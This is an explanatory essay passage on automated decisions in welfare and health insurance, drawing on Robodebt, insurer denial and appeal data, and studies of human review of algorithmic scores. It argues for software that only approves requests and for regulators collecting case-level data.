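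An error rate of 13% is still serious. Patients appealed only 7.5% of denials in 2019. If every reversal corrected a mistake, about six of every 100 denials were wrong and reversed, and another seven were wrong and never appealed. The reversal rate doesn't include the wrong denials that patients never appealed.

A patient deciding whether to appeal an insurer's denial wants to know her chance of winning, and the results of earlier appeals over the same kind of care are a reasonable guide to it. If insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed, she should very probably appeal, though a researcher couldn't conclude from that figure that 95% of all denials were wrong.

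### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an institution corrects only the cases that people contest. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated calculations, without machine learning, to demand money back from people who had received welfare. The scheme compared people's annual income in tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If they didn't supply payslips to explain a difference, sometimes from years earlier, it spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

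Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits for 13 fortnights without earning anything. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. She would appear to have failed to report A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, and would get a bill for money she didn't owe.

The scheme failed on all five points in the table for judging an institution. Early letters didn't make clear that the government would average people's income. The scheme went ahead although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. People had to disprove debts that the government hadn't properly established. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't by itself prove a debt. The department didn't appeal or apply his reasoning to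 anyone else. Because the tribunal didn't publish those decisions, other people who owed nothing couldn't cite them.

A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By then the government had settled a class action over about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts claimed from some 433,000 people. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The government eventually bore much of the cost, but only after people had spent years worrying, borrowing and paying.

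A human reviewer could have spotted the student's problem in minutes by checking her employment dates, but anyone outside the department would have struggled to see the pattern of errors. For that reason, patients may benefit more from HHS OIG's recommendation about nursing facilities, that the government regularly collect data on individual requests, than from another right to complain. With such data, a regulator can see that insurers denied 40% of requests from nursing home residents and 11% of those from everyone else, which no single patient could have discovered.

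### Whether human review corrects mistakes

Many of these laws rely on a human reviewer, but reviewers often defer to software, as the studies of doctors showed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He warns that requiring oversight can make matters worse by making bad systems look respectable.

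Some reviewers catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk in each call but showed some wrong scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

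The lawsuit against Cigna, by contrast, alleges that doctors denied claims in batches at a rate of about one per second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint. Cigna disputes the criticism of its system. If the allegation is true, the doctors' signatures added no information to the software's result, because nobody can read a medical record in a second.

The difference between these two cases suggests that someone contesting a decision should ask for a reviewer who didn't make the first decision, will read the original records and can change the result without asking permission. New evidence also helps, such as a letter from her doctor about why nine days is too long to wait. Without it, the second reviewer may look at the same score and agree.

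### Where automated decisions are better

People who make these decisions without AI are often slow and inconsistent. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case. Software that gives the same price for the same facts removes this variation.

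Human error also contributes to wrong denials by health insurers. In HHS OIG's 2019 sample, 18% of the claims that insurers refused to pay for care already given met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own. Most of these mistakes came from staff errors in manual reviews, such as overlooking a document, and from systems that the insurer had programmed or updated incorrectly. Banning AI would not prevent the staff errors. In the 2024 nursing facility data, one insurer denied 0.4% of requests and another denied 23%. Differences between their patients may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

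Consistency only helps if the rule is right. Robodebt misjudged everyone with uneven earnings because it applied the same faulty rule to them all. A careless official would have made some of those mistakes, but not hundreds of thousands. The case for automation is therefore strongest where the rule is simple, lawful and tested on real cases, and where errors are easy to reverse.

Approvals meet the last condition much better than denials do. Approving a scan that a patient doesn't need costs the insurer some money, while denying one that she does need may seriously harm her health. An insurer could let software approve requests immediately and send all the others to a person. If staff now spend five minutes on each of 1,000 requests and software approved 850 of them, the staff could spend about 33 minutes on each of the remaining 150 in the same total time. Most patients would get a faster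 answer, and those at risk of a denial would get a proper review.

This would fail if the insurer used the saved time to cut staff instead. It could also be unfair in a way that's hard to notice if the software sent one group's requests to the slow queue more often than another's without denying any of them. A regulator would need to check waiting times as well as denials.

The woman's clinic could divide the work the same way. Software can read a form at eleven at night, when no receptionist is there, and alert the nurse on call if the form looks urgent. But a nurse should read the form before the clinic asks anyone to wait nine days.
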